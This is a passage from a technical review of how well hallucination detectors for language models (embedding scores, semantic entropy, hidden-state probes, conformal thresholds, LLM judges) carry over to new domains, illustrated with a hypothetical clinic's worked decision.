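An earlier version of the paper shows how much this choice can matter. The directional index, which checks whether an answer departs from its question in the usual direction, reached an AUROC of 0.958 in a test with 142 false answers about finance, medicine and law. Those answers redefined terms or invented institutions and mechanisms, so they contained foreign content by design. The AUROC also varied with the encoder, from 0.80 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.88 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.96 with sentence-t5-large. Marín attributes this to the number of dimensions, but the last two encoders both have 768.

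Marín also tested the index on three datasets whose errors other people had annotated. ExpertQA has claims from 32 fields that specialists checked, FELM has general knowledge and writing tasks, and WikiBio has biographies written by GPT-3. The table gives AUROC.

| Dataset | Pairs | Directional index (95% interval) | NLI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 900 | 0.695 (0.654 to 0.738) | 0.452 |
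| FELM | 81 | 0.648 (0.510 to 0.801) | 0.624 |
| WikiBio | 102 | 0.581 (0.416 to 0.695) | 0.712 |

The ExpertQA result is the most reliable of the three and shows a modest signal in specialist text. The lead over the NLI model is weaker evidence, because that model received only the question and the answer, and a question rarely entails its answer. On WikiBio, the index can't be distinguished from guessing.

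Marín's explanation is that WikiBio's annotators marked any wrong detail, while the errors in ExpertQA depart further from plausible answers. This may be right, but Marín proposed it after seeing the scores and defines the boundary between the two kinds of error geometrically. In an independent test, people would sort the errors into the two kinds before anyone computed a score.

The same datasets provide a small test of transfer. With a reference direction from ExpertQA, the index scored 0.822 on FELM. A direction from FELM scored only 0.653 on ExpertQA, compared with 0.691 for ExpertQA's own, although Marín calls the transfer symmetric. In this analysis FELM's own direction also scored 0.822, well above the 0.648 in the table, so results on 81 pairs are unstable. A direction from WikiBio scored 0.200 on FELM and 0.288 on ExpertQA, so it usually ranked false answers as safer than true ones.

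### Style on TruthfulQA

Marín tested whether a low cosine similarity between question and answer identifies the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. On the 817 pairs, this rule had an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answers tended to lie closer to their questions than the true answers did. A logistic regression trained on the embeddings nevertheless reached 0.731 in cross-validation, which seems to contradict the claim that embeddings can't detect such errors.

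Marín concludes that the classifier detects style, since true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than false ones. The directional index scored 0.535, with an interval that includes 0.5, when its reference direction was computed from 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest. The surface features in *Judging by the Cover* separated the answers almost as well as the classifier, which supports the style explanation. But Marín didn't match the answers for length or hedging, so part of the 0.731 could still come from something other than style.

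A clinic that trained on such data would get a classifier that treats cautious wording as a sign that an answer is correct. If the clinic later changed its prompt to ask for brief, direct answers, the classifier would start to flag correct drafts as possible errors.

Cosine scores also fall below chance on data other than TruthfulQA. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), three scores based on the cosine of sentence embeddings had AUCs of about 0.41 on 5,000 test examples, compared with 0.86 for the best hidden-state probe. Reversing the sign of the scores would raise the AUC only to 0.59, and a clinic would need labels for new data to know which sign to use.

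### False alarms when a score must catch 95% of errors

Sinha measured how many faithful answers a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the false ones. The detector averages three scores: the answer's distance from the source document, an NLI model's estimate of whether the document supports the answer, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the document. Sinha set each threshold on known false answers from the same dataset, using conformal prediction, which is discussed as a remedy in the next section.

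| Dataset | Origin of the false answers | False answers caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Made by six models while answering | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Made by GPT-3 in biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped-in answers are easy to detect because they answer a different question. Their average score was 0.493, against 0.110 for faithful answers, and the two groups didn't overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 for hallucinated answers and 0.302 for faithful ones. A developer who tested only on swapped-in answers would expect the detector to be almost perfect.

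Accepting more missed errors on HaluEval didn't help. A threshold that caught 81% of the false answers also flagged 90% of the faithful ones, and one that caught 67% flagged about 78%. Random flagging would flag both groups at the same rate, so the detector was worse than chance at these thresholds. Document similarity alone did no better, and replacing the encoder with OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large still gave a 100% false alarm rate.

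GPT-4o mini did much better when asked whether the document supported the answer. It flagged 7% of faithful answers (95% interval 3.4% to 13.7%) but caught only 67% of false ones. Sinha also tested a combination of two NLI models, which caught 93% of false answers but flagged 57% of faithful ones. If these rates held for 1,000 of the clinic's drafts, 100 of them wrong, the workload would be as follows.

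| Detector | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts missed | Correct drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the source document | 94 | 6 | 900 |
| Two NLI models | 93 | 7 | 513 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 67 | 33 | 63 |

Sinha concludes that only reasoning succeeds and every method based on semantic similarity fails. The NLI result doesn't fit this conclusion, since 57% is far better than the 93% expected from random flagging. Which detector suits the clinic depends on how serious a missed error would be. The judge saves the pharmacists a lot of reading, but a third of the wrong drafts would still get through.

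Several of these percentages are based on few answers. The RAGTruth test had only 65 faithful answers, so the 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from 77% to 95%. Only about 8% of the 238 WikiBio texts were faithful, so the 50% comes from fewer than 20 texts. The 91.6% accuracy on WikiBio is no better than the accuracy of flagging every text.

In Sinha's reported averages, false texts score higher than faithful ones on WikiBio (0.162 versus 0.066), and false answers also score higher on HaluEval, by a smaller margin. Sinha writes that the score's direction is reversed on WikiBio, but these averages don't show a reversal.

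### Two opposite results on HaluEval

Marín reports an AUROC of 0.941 for cosine similarity on HaluEval, the benchmark on which Sinha's detector flagged every faithful answer. The results differ mainly because Marín's cosine compares the answer with the question, while Sinha's scores compare it with the source document. Marín's other index, which divides the answer's angle to the question by its angle to the document, had AUROCs of 0.776 to 0.824 with five encoders. Including the document thus gave a lower AUROC than using the question alone, which suggests that the useful signal isn't support from the source.

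The 0.941 on HaluEval probably reflects the form of the answers more than their truth. To build the dataset, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a source passage and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible false one. The instructions allowed the false answer to be about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT then picked the more plausible of two attempts. In one example, the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". When the right answer is a single word, as here, five extra words leave room to repeat part of the question, which would bring the false answer's vector closer to the question's. *The Illusion of Progress* confirms that false answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

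Other paired datasets have the same flaw. *Beyond Binary Detection* examines 15,443 pairs of financial answers, in which false answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Three-quarters of the false answers have at least 55 words, while half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer.

A signal based on form may not work on a different task. In an earlier version of Marín's paper, the directional index scored 0.99 on HaluEval's questions and 0.68 on its dialogues when each had its own reference direction. With the directions swapped, it scored 0.38 on questions and 0.61 on dialogues. Marín attributes the drop to supposed differences between domains in how a model fabricates. But the index computes its reference directions from faithful answers only, and those directions were almost perpendicular, so the correct answers in the two tasks must also relate to their questions differently.

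The choice of metric explains a smaller part of the disagreement. An AUROC of 0.941 summarizes performance across all thresholds, while Sinha uses a single demanding one. If the scores of false and faithful answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.941 means that catching 95% of the false answers also flags 29% of the faithful ones. That false-alarm rate is high for an AUROC that looks excellent, but it is still far from 100%.

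Finally, Sinha calls HaluEval's errors real, but Marín calls them prompted and is right about the question-answering part. This matters because Sinha infers, partly by comparing HaluEval with GPT-3's biographies, that models trained on human feedback make errors that are harder to detect with embeddings. Errors that ChatGPT wrote on request can't show which errors it makes on its own. RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors are natural. Its false alarm rates ranged only from 86% to 89% across model families, which supports the finding that similarity to a source fails to detect such errors but shows no trend between models.

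HaluEval does contain some natural errors. People checked ChatGPT's responses to 5,000 user requests and found unsupported or false content in 19.5% of them. But Li, Cheng and colleagues chose those requests by sampling three responses to each of 52,000 requests and keeping the 5,000 whose responses differed most. The set therefore probably contains few errors that ChatGPT repeats every time, and a spread score could perform better on it than in a clinic.

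### How often models repeat an error

The measured rate of repeated errors depends on what counts as a repetition. Li, Dai and Li (2026) used the strictest count in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. They sampled ten answers to each SQuAD question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and for about 12% of the wrong answers, all ten samples were identical. This share would be higher if it included samples that repeat the error in other words.

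Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B still answer a question wrongly when the prompt changes. They used factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. After a wrong answer, they tried ten rewordings of the question with several instructions and sampling settings. In 62% of cases at least one attempt was right, in 2% none was right but at least one expressed uncertainty, and in 36% no attempt was right or expressed uncertainty. In that 36%, the model may have given different wrong answers to different rewordings.

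Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain changed these shares to 64%, 4% and 32%. Most of the persistent errors therefore came from questions on which the model would express uncertainty if instructed to. A clinic could easily try this instruction before building an estimator, although it did not reduce the errors that rewording could correct.

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that agrees in meaning with all 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5. They counted these errors on SciQ and TriviaQA for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher, so they made up a larger share of all errors.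 The models tested are smaller and older than the best ones a clinic could buy today, so a clinic should measure the rate for its own model by resampling the questions that the model answered wrongly.

Papers use "confabulation" for different kinds of error. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that semantic entropy's developers use it for the errors their score targets, which vary between samples, and treat confidently wrong answers as a separate category. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist under every rewording, which is almost the opposite. Marín uses it for invented foreign content. A detector validated on "confabulations" may therefore have been tested on any of these.

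### Detecting repeated errors

Tan and colleagues compared detectors on equal numbers of self-consistent errors and errors that vary, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models and two datasets. The transferred probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
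| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(true) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, in-domain | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, transferred | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one in the ranking. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, so a share of 92% gives 0.46. Embedding-based spread scores were not among the detectors tested, but they have the same problem. They can still pick up differences in wording between samples, but these differences have no obvious connection with truth.

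The drops for the other detectors are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. Self-consistent errors look more like correct answers even in the model's hidden states. Probes are also more sensitive to a change of data on these errors. Moving a probe to the other dataset lowered its score by 0.06 on self-consistent errors and by 0.02 on errors that vary, although both datasets consist of short factual questions.

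Semantic entropy relies on disagreement, so its AUROC depends on what share of the wrong answers are self-consistent. If that share is $c$, these averages give an overall AUROC of about $0.46c+0.88(1-c)$, because AUROC is an average over wrong answers.

| Self-consistent share of errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.83 |
| 36% | 0.73 |
| 60% | 0.63 |

If a clinic upgrades to a better model, its spread score could therefore become worse at detecting errors. The new model would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be the kind that the score can't detect. This change would lower the AUROC even if the questions and the encoder stayed the same.

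Common misconceptions are an extreme case. Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy did barely better than guessing on TruthfulQA. It averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, when the maximum with five samples is 1.61.

Detectors can also appear to work because they flag answers that already admit doubt. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, which gave their highest average scores to questions on which the model expressed uncertainty. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", the detectors missed an average of 50% of the persistent errors that remained. The miss rate varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, and the remaining errors were only 4% of the total. Still, a clinic should exclude drafts that say "I'm not sure" when calculating the AUROC, since staff can see the doubt without an estimator.

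A second language model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 in-domain and from 0.75 to 0.83 after transfer.

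Most of the gain can come from the second model alone. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, a probe on that model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825 for self-consistent errors. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the second probe was slightly worse than the first (0.813), but together they reached 0.845. A clinic without access to its answering model's hidden states would therefore lose little by probing only a large open model, at least on short factual questions.

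## Adjusting or replacing an estimator that does not transfer

An estimator can fail on new data because it no longer ranks wrong answers above right ones, or only because its threshold is wrong for that data. A clinic can find out which by grading a sample of answers from the new department and computing the AUROC.

### A local test and its error

The AUROC of a small sample can be far from the true value. Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived the usual formula for its standard error. With $n_W$ wrong answers, $n_R$ right ones and an AUROC of $A$,

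$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_W-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_R-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_W\,n_R}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both outrank the same right one, and $Q_2$ the chance that one wrong answer outranks two right ones. For an AUROC of 0.70, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the standard error is $\sqrt{13.57/10{,}000}=0.037$, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC.

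| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error at 0.70 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.068 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.052 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.030 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.018 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

The number of examples in the rarer class limits how precisely the clinic can estimate the AUROC. If one draft in ten is wrong, 200 random drafts contain about 20 errors, and the clinic would have to grade about 1,000 to find 100. It can't save work by grading only the drafts that the estimator flags, because the AUROC has to include the errors that score low.

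The formula is accurate enough for this purpose. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* finds that it agrees closely with a method that uses the full ranking, based on forty real datasets. However, the formula assumes independent cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the true error may be larger when one patient contributes several lesions, and the same applies to several drafts about one patient.

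Suppose the estimator had an AUROC of 0.85 on the old data. The local result then suggests what to do:

- If the AUROC is still about 0.85 but the estimator flags far too many drafts or too few, the clinic needs a new threshold.
- If the AUROC has dropped to 0.60 and a classifier trained on local labels does much better in cross-validation, the clinic should retrain.
- If neither version beats MSP or a rule based on task and length, the clinic should abandon the estimator.

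An AUROC of 0.75 from 20 errors fits more than one of these cases, and the only sensible response is to grade more drafts.

### Setting a new threshold

Setting a new threshold is the easiest remedy, but its reliability also depends on how many errors the clinic has found. If the clinic sets the threshold to catch 80% of 100 known errors, the share of future errors caught has a standard error of about four percentage points. With 20 known errors, the standard error rises to about nine points.

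The clinic should choose the threshold based on its own error rate and reading time instead of copying the one that gave the best F1 elsewhere. The thresholds Cherif set on multiple-choice questions, where errors were rare, gave an F1 of only about 0.4 on the two datasets where most answers were wrong. Flagging every answer in those two datasets would have given a much higher F1.

Without labels, the clinic can control its workload by flagging the most uncertain 20% of drafts in the new department, but it won't know what share of the errors this catches.

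### Retraining on local answers

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset usually work, even where a transferred probe fails, so retraining is the natural next step. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained logistic regressions on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, another dialogue dataset. In-domain AUROC averaged 0.952. Most of the signal lay along the direction from the average hidden state for right answers to the average for wrong ones, and removing that direction reduced an unregularised classifier to chance (0.499).

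These directions had an average cosine of only 0.12 between datasets, or an angle of about 83°. Scoring answers by a dataset's own direction alone gave an in-domain AUROC of 0.834. In the simple rotation model from the section on new datasets, turning the direction by 83° would reduce the AUROC to about 0.55.

With 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, a Mistral 7B probe reached an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for a probe trained fully in-domain. Its gain over guessing (0.5) was less than half that of the in-domain probe, although Lee and colleagues call this a rapid recovery. With 500 labels, a clinic should expect a usable ranking at best.

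How much retraining a new subject needs may depend on whether the format changes too. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, and the directions for the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85. They conclude that directions differ between datasets mainly because the types of hallucination differ. But the two halves share a format and writing style, so the comparison can't rule out dataset quirks as the cause. Either way, a new subject with the same kind of question should be easier to adapt to than a new task.

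The labels have to come from graded answers that the model wrote; textbook questions with invented wrong answers are a poor substitute. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a probe fitted to ready-made right and wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.943 on such answers, but the same probe direction scored 0.477 on the model's own answers to the benchmark.

With 200 labels or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results by first reducing the hidden states to three dimensions with partial least squares. With 500 or more, logistic regression on all dimensions was better.

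*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) argues that a small training set can help transfer, because neural probes learn broad, shared features before they fit the details of one dataset. Its method looks for instability over the course of a model's reasoning. The supporting learning-curve experiment used 10 to 1,000 training examples from the same dataset as the test examples, so it shows how fast the method learns but does not test transfer.

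Unlabelled text may also help. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes fine-tuning an observer model on correct text from the new domain. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89 without new hallucination labels. The experiment covered only claims that contradict a supplied source or lack support in it. A clinic could try this with its approved letters and leaflets, but it would still need graded drafts to check whether the change had helped.

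### Normalising the score

When one estimator serves several departments, its scores may be higher in one than in another for reasons unrelated to errors. Subtracting each department's average score and dividing by its standard deviation removes this difference without any correctness labels. This doesn't change the ranking within a department, and it discards a useful signal if one department does get more wrong answers.

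*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) normalises each answer against altered copies of itself. It tests three scores computed inside Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden score is the log-determinant of the Gram matrix of an answer's token vectors, divided by the number of tokens. Matrix entropy is the entropy of that matrix's eigenvalues, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

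The answer to each question was the product of two numbers, the year of an event, or the number of times a word appears in a list. Every response followed the same template, and the researchers made wrong responses by adding a whole number to the right answer. For the smallest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on history and 0.51 on counting, but 0.56 on all three tasks pooled.

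The normalisation works as follows.

1. Find the answer inside the response, here a number.
2. Make six copies of the response with the number changed by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5.
3. Run all seven versions through the model and compute the score $f$ of each.
4. Subtract the average $\mu$ of the six copies from the original's score and divide by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

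Suppose a right answer about history scores 8, while its copies average 9 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A wrong answer in multiplication scores 5.1, and its copies average 5 with the same standard deviation. The raw scores rank the right answer as more uncertain. The normalised scores are −2 for the right answer and 0.2 for the wrong one, so they correctly rank the wrong answer as more uncertain.

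On the pooled questions, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score and by about 40 points, to 0.96, for the other two. The normalised hidden score did better on the pooled questions than the raw score had on any single subject, so removing the differences between subjects can't explain the whole gain. The procedure also adds new information, because it tests whether the model treats this number differently from its neighbours.

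The method doesn't need to know which domain a question belongs to, but it needs suitable alternatives. For a dose, these might be other doses. For a diagnosis, someone would have to list other plausible diagnoses. The method also needs access to hidden states or attention weights, and six extra passes per answer. Yeats and colleagues report the best layer for each result, which makes all the figures look somewhat better.

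The larger doubt is whether the gain would carry over to a model's own mistakes, since the researchers introduced the errors in this test themselves. If a model has learned a wrong dose as correct, it may well distinguish that dose from its neighbours just as it would a right one, and the normalised score would then fail to flag it as wrong.

### Falling back on sequence probability

On short answers, MSP often outperforms a probe that has moved to new data. Stacey and colleagues therefore built Hybrid Back-Off, which shifts weight from a SAPLMA probe to MSP as an answer gets further from the probe's training data. For each new answer, it ranks the Mahalanobis distance among those of the $N$ training answers and divides the rank by $N+1$, which gives a number $R$ between 0 and 1. The weight on MSP is

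$$w_{\text{MSP}}=\min(R+0.5,\;1),$$

and the probe gets the rest. The two scores are percentile ranks, so that they share a scale. If the probe ranks an answer at 0.9 for uncertainty, MSP ranks it at 0.4 and $R$ is 0.2, the combined score is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.4=0.55$. Once an answer lies beyond the median training distance, the probe has no influence at all.

The table gives PRR averaged over three datasets. The last column covers the three ProbeDrift settings where the training data came from a single dataset for the same task or from a different task.

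| Answers and model | MSP | Hybrid, in-domain | Hybrid, mixed training data | Hybrid, larger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Short, Gemma 2 9B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Long, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Long, Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.10 to −0.08 |

For short answers, the hybrid is a safe way to keep a probe's in-domain advantage. But under the larger shifts it only matches MSP, so a clinic that knows its data are new could use MSP alone. For long answers, the hybrid falls back on a score that doesn't work, and even in-domain it does worse than the probe alone (0.32 with both models).

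The method also ranks each answer against the whole test set, which a clinic handling one draft at a time doesn't have. The clinic could rank each new draft against a stored batch of recent ones, though the batch would have to come from the same department.

### Combining several scores

Averaging helps when scores make different mistakes. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 0.70 and follow normal distributions with equal spread for right and wrong answers. If their correlation within each group is $\rho$, the AUROC of their average is

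$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.70)\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\right).$$

That gives 0.77 if the scores are independent and 0.71 if their correlation is 0.8. Averaging a score that achieves 0.70 with an independent one that has stopped working lowers the result to 0.64, so the clinic should run the local test on each score before combining them.

Bakman and colleagues combined all the uncertainty methods they had tested, using 100 labelled examples to put the scores on a common scale. Standardising uses only the scores' mean and spread. Calibrating, which they did with isotonic regression, requires labels and turns each score into a probability that the answer is correct. The table gives PRR.

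| Combination | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of standardised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree on calibrated scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

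The linear model matched or beat the best single method in all four columns, while simple averaging beat it in only one. The linear model's result is better than it looks because a clinic wouldn't know in advance which single method was best. The decision tree probably overfitted the 100 examples.

The 100 examples appear to come from the same dataset as the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a combination still works under a distribution shift. Many of the methods also need sampled answers, and a clinic would more realistically combine two or three.

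### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. With 99 wrong answers and a target of catching 95% of errors, the procedure that Sinha used becomes:

1. Compute the uncertainty scores of 99 wrong answers that played no part in training.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by the allowed miss rate of 0.05, which gives 5, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.
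4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

The guarantee depends on the new wrong answer being exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it escapes only if it ranks among the lowest five. (When the product in step 3 isn't a whole number, Sinha rounds up. The guarantee strictly requires rounding down, but the difference hardly matters with about 600 examples.) The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the true rate for any one threshold typically differs from it by about two percentage points.

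This argument fails when the department changes. If scores follow a normal distribution and the new department's errors score half a standard deviation lower, a threshold set to catch 95% of errors in the old department catches only 87% in the new one. If they score a full standard deviation lower, it catches 74%.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured this loss on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. They used a related form of the method, which returns a set of answer options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated the method on one subject and tested it on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. Every model had pairs where the sets contained the right answer well below 90% of the time, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short.

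Their remedy embeds the calibration questions and a batch of unlabelled new ones with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and gives more weight to calibration questions that look like new ones. Median coverage rose for every model, and the answer sets grew modestly.

Reweighting uses up data quickly. Suppose that 20 of 500 calibration questions resemble the new ones and get a weight of 10, while the rest get 0.1. The effective sample size is

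$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{248^2}{2{,}004.8}\approx 31 .$$

As a safeguard, the method also adds one imaginary example with an infinite score and a weight equal to the largest real one. This example has 10/258, or 3.9%, of the total weight. If only eight questions were similar, it would have 7.2%. That exceeds an allowed miss rate of 5%, so the threshold would be infinite and every set would contain all the options, which is valid but gives the user no information.

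The remedy also assumes that questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions. It can't repair a probe that has started to rank right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones.

Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee covers only the wrong answers. The four steps don't limit the share of right answers that the threshold flags. Under the same normal model, that share depends on the AUROC.

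| AUROC | Right answers flagged when catching 80% of errors | When catching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 54% | 82% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 25% |

Sinha's thresholds show the extreme case. On swapped-in answers, the threshold was 0.474, and no faithful answer reached it. On HaluEval, the threshold had to drop to 0.060, far below the faithful answers' average, to catch 95% of the false answers. The detector met its guarantee almost exactly, but it also flagged every faithful answer.

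Conformal filtering of individual claims has a similar weakness. It deletes low-scoring claims until all the remaining ones are true with a chosen probability. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success even though it is useless to the reader. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often produced empty answers, and that the guarantee failed when the calibration data differed from the test data. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim.

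### Checking sources or asking a judge

If the estimator fails the local test even after retraining, the clinic can compare each draft with a source. A pharmacist, an NLI model or a language model acting as judge can make the comparison.

| Method | Access needed | Graded local answers needed | Extra work per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained probe | Hidden states, from the answering model or an open observer | Several hundred or more | At most one pass of a model |
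| Spread score | Text only | For the threshold and test | 10 to 20 sampled answers |
| NLI check | Text and a source | For the threshold and test | Passes of a small model, often one per claim |
| Language-model judge | Text and a source | For the test | One call to a language model |
| Pharmacist | Text and a source | None | Several minutes of staff time |

Sinha used GPT-4o mini as a judge, giving it the document and the response and asking for a one-word verdict, at a cost of about $0.02 for 200 checks. It raised far fewer false alarms than the embedding scores but missed a third of the errors. Sinha attributes its success to reasoning, although the prompt left no room for written reasoning. A stronger model that could work through each claim in writing might catch more errors but would cost more. Using an outside service also means sending it the drafts, which may rule it out for patient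 letters.

NLI models need even less computation, but the evidence on their quality is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that NLI models scored claims at least as well as prompted language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. In Sinha's test, two NLI models together flagged more than half of the faithful answers. One difference is that Chen and colleagues scored single claims. They also supplied a reference known to contain the necessary information. If a clinic's search returns the wrong leaflet, neither an NLI model nor a judge can tell whether the draft is true.

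Both need the same local test as any other estimator. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the clinic should measure the share of errors the judge catches and the share of correct drafts it flags.

### A worked decision for a new department

Suppose the clinic opens a rheumatology service. The clinic's probe runs on an open observer model and had an AUROC of 0.86 on cardiology drafts. Pharmacists grade 400 random rheumatology drafts without seeing any scores and find 100 errors. The grading takes 20 hours, at three minutes per draft. The figures below are invented but within the range of those in published tests.

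The old probe has an AUROC of 0.58 on these drafts, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.65. A new threshold can't raise that. MSP, computed on the same observer model, reaches 0.66, and a rule based on task and length reaches 0.60. A probe retrained on the 400 drafts reaches 0.71 in cross-validation, but this is only 0.05 above MSP, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.03. A judge given the retrieved guideline flags 72 of the 100 wrong drafts and 30 of the 300 right ones.

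About 250 of every 1,000 drafts will be wrong, and the pharmacists have time to read 400. The table shows estimates of how many errors they would find, assuming normally distributed scores. In the last two rows, they first read the 255 drafts that the judge flags and then the 145 most uncertain of the others.

| How the clinic chooses 400 drafts | Errors found, of 250 |
|---|---|
| At random | 100 |
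| Old probe | 121 |
| MSP | 143 |
| Retrained probe | 157 |
| Judge, then MSP | 206 |
| Judge, then retrained probe | 210 |

The last two figures may be too high, because errors that the judge misses are probably also harder to detect with the other scores. Even if the second step worked no better than random reading, the total would still be about 194.

On these numbers, the clinic should retire the old probe and use the judge followed by MSP. The retrained probe would find about four more errors per 1,000 drafts, but that difference is within the noise and doesn't justify maintaining a classifier. About 44 wrong drafts would still get through. That may be too many for some drugs, such as methotrexate, which is dangerous when a patient takes the weekly dose every day. If so, pharmacists should read every draft about those drugs, regardless of its score. If the clinic later changes the answering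 model, the prompt or its collection of guidelines, it needs to grade a new sample.
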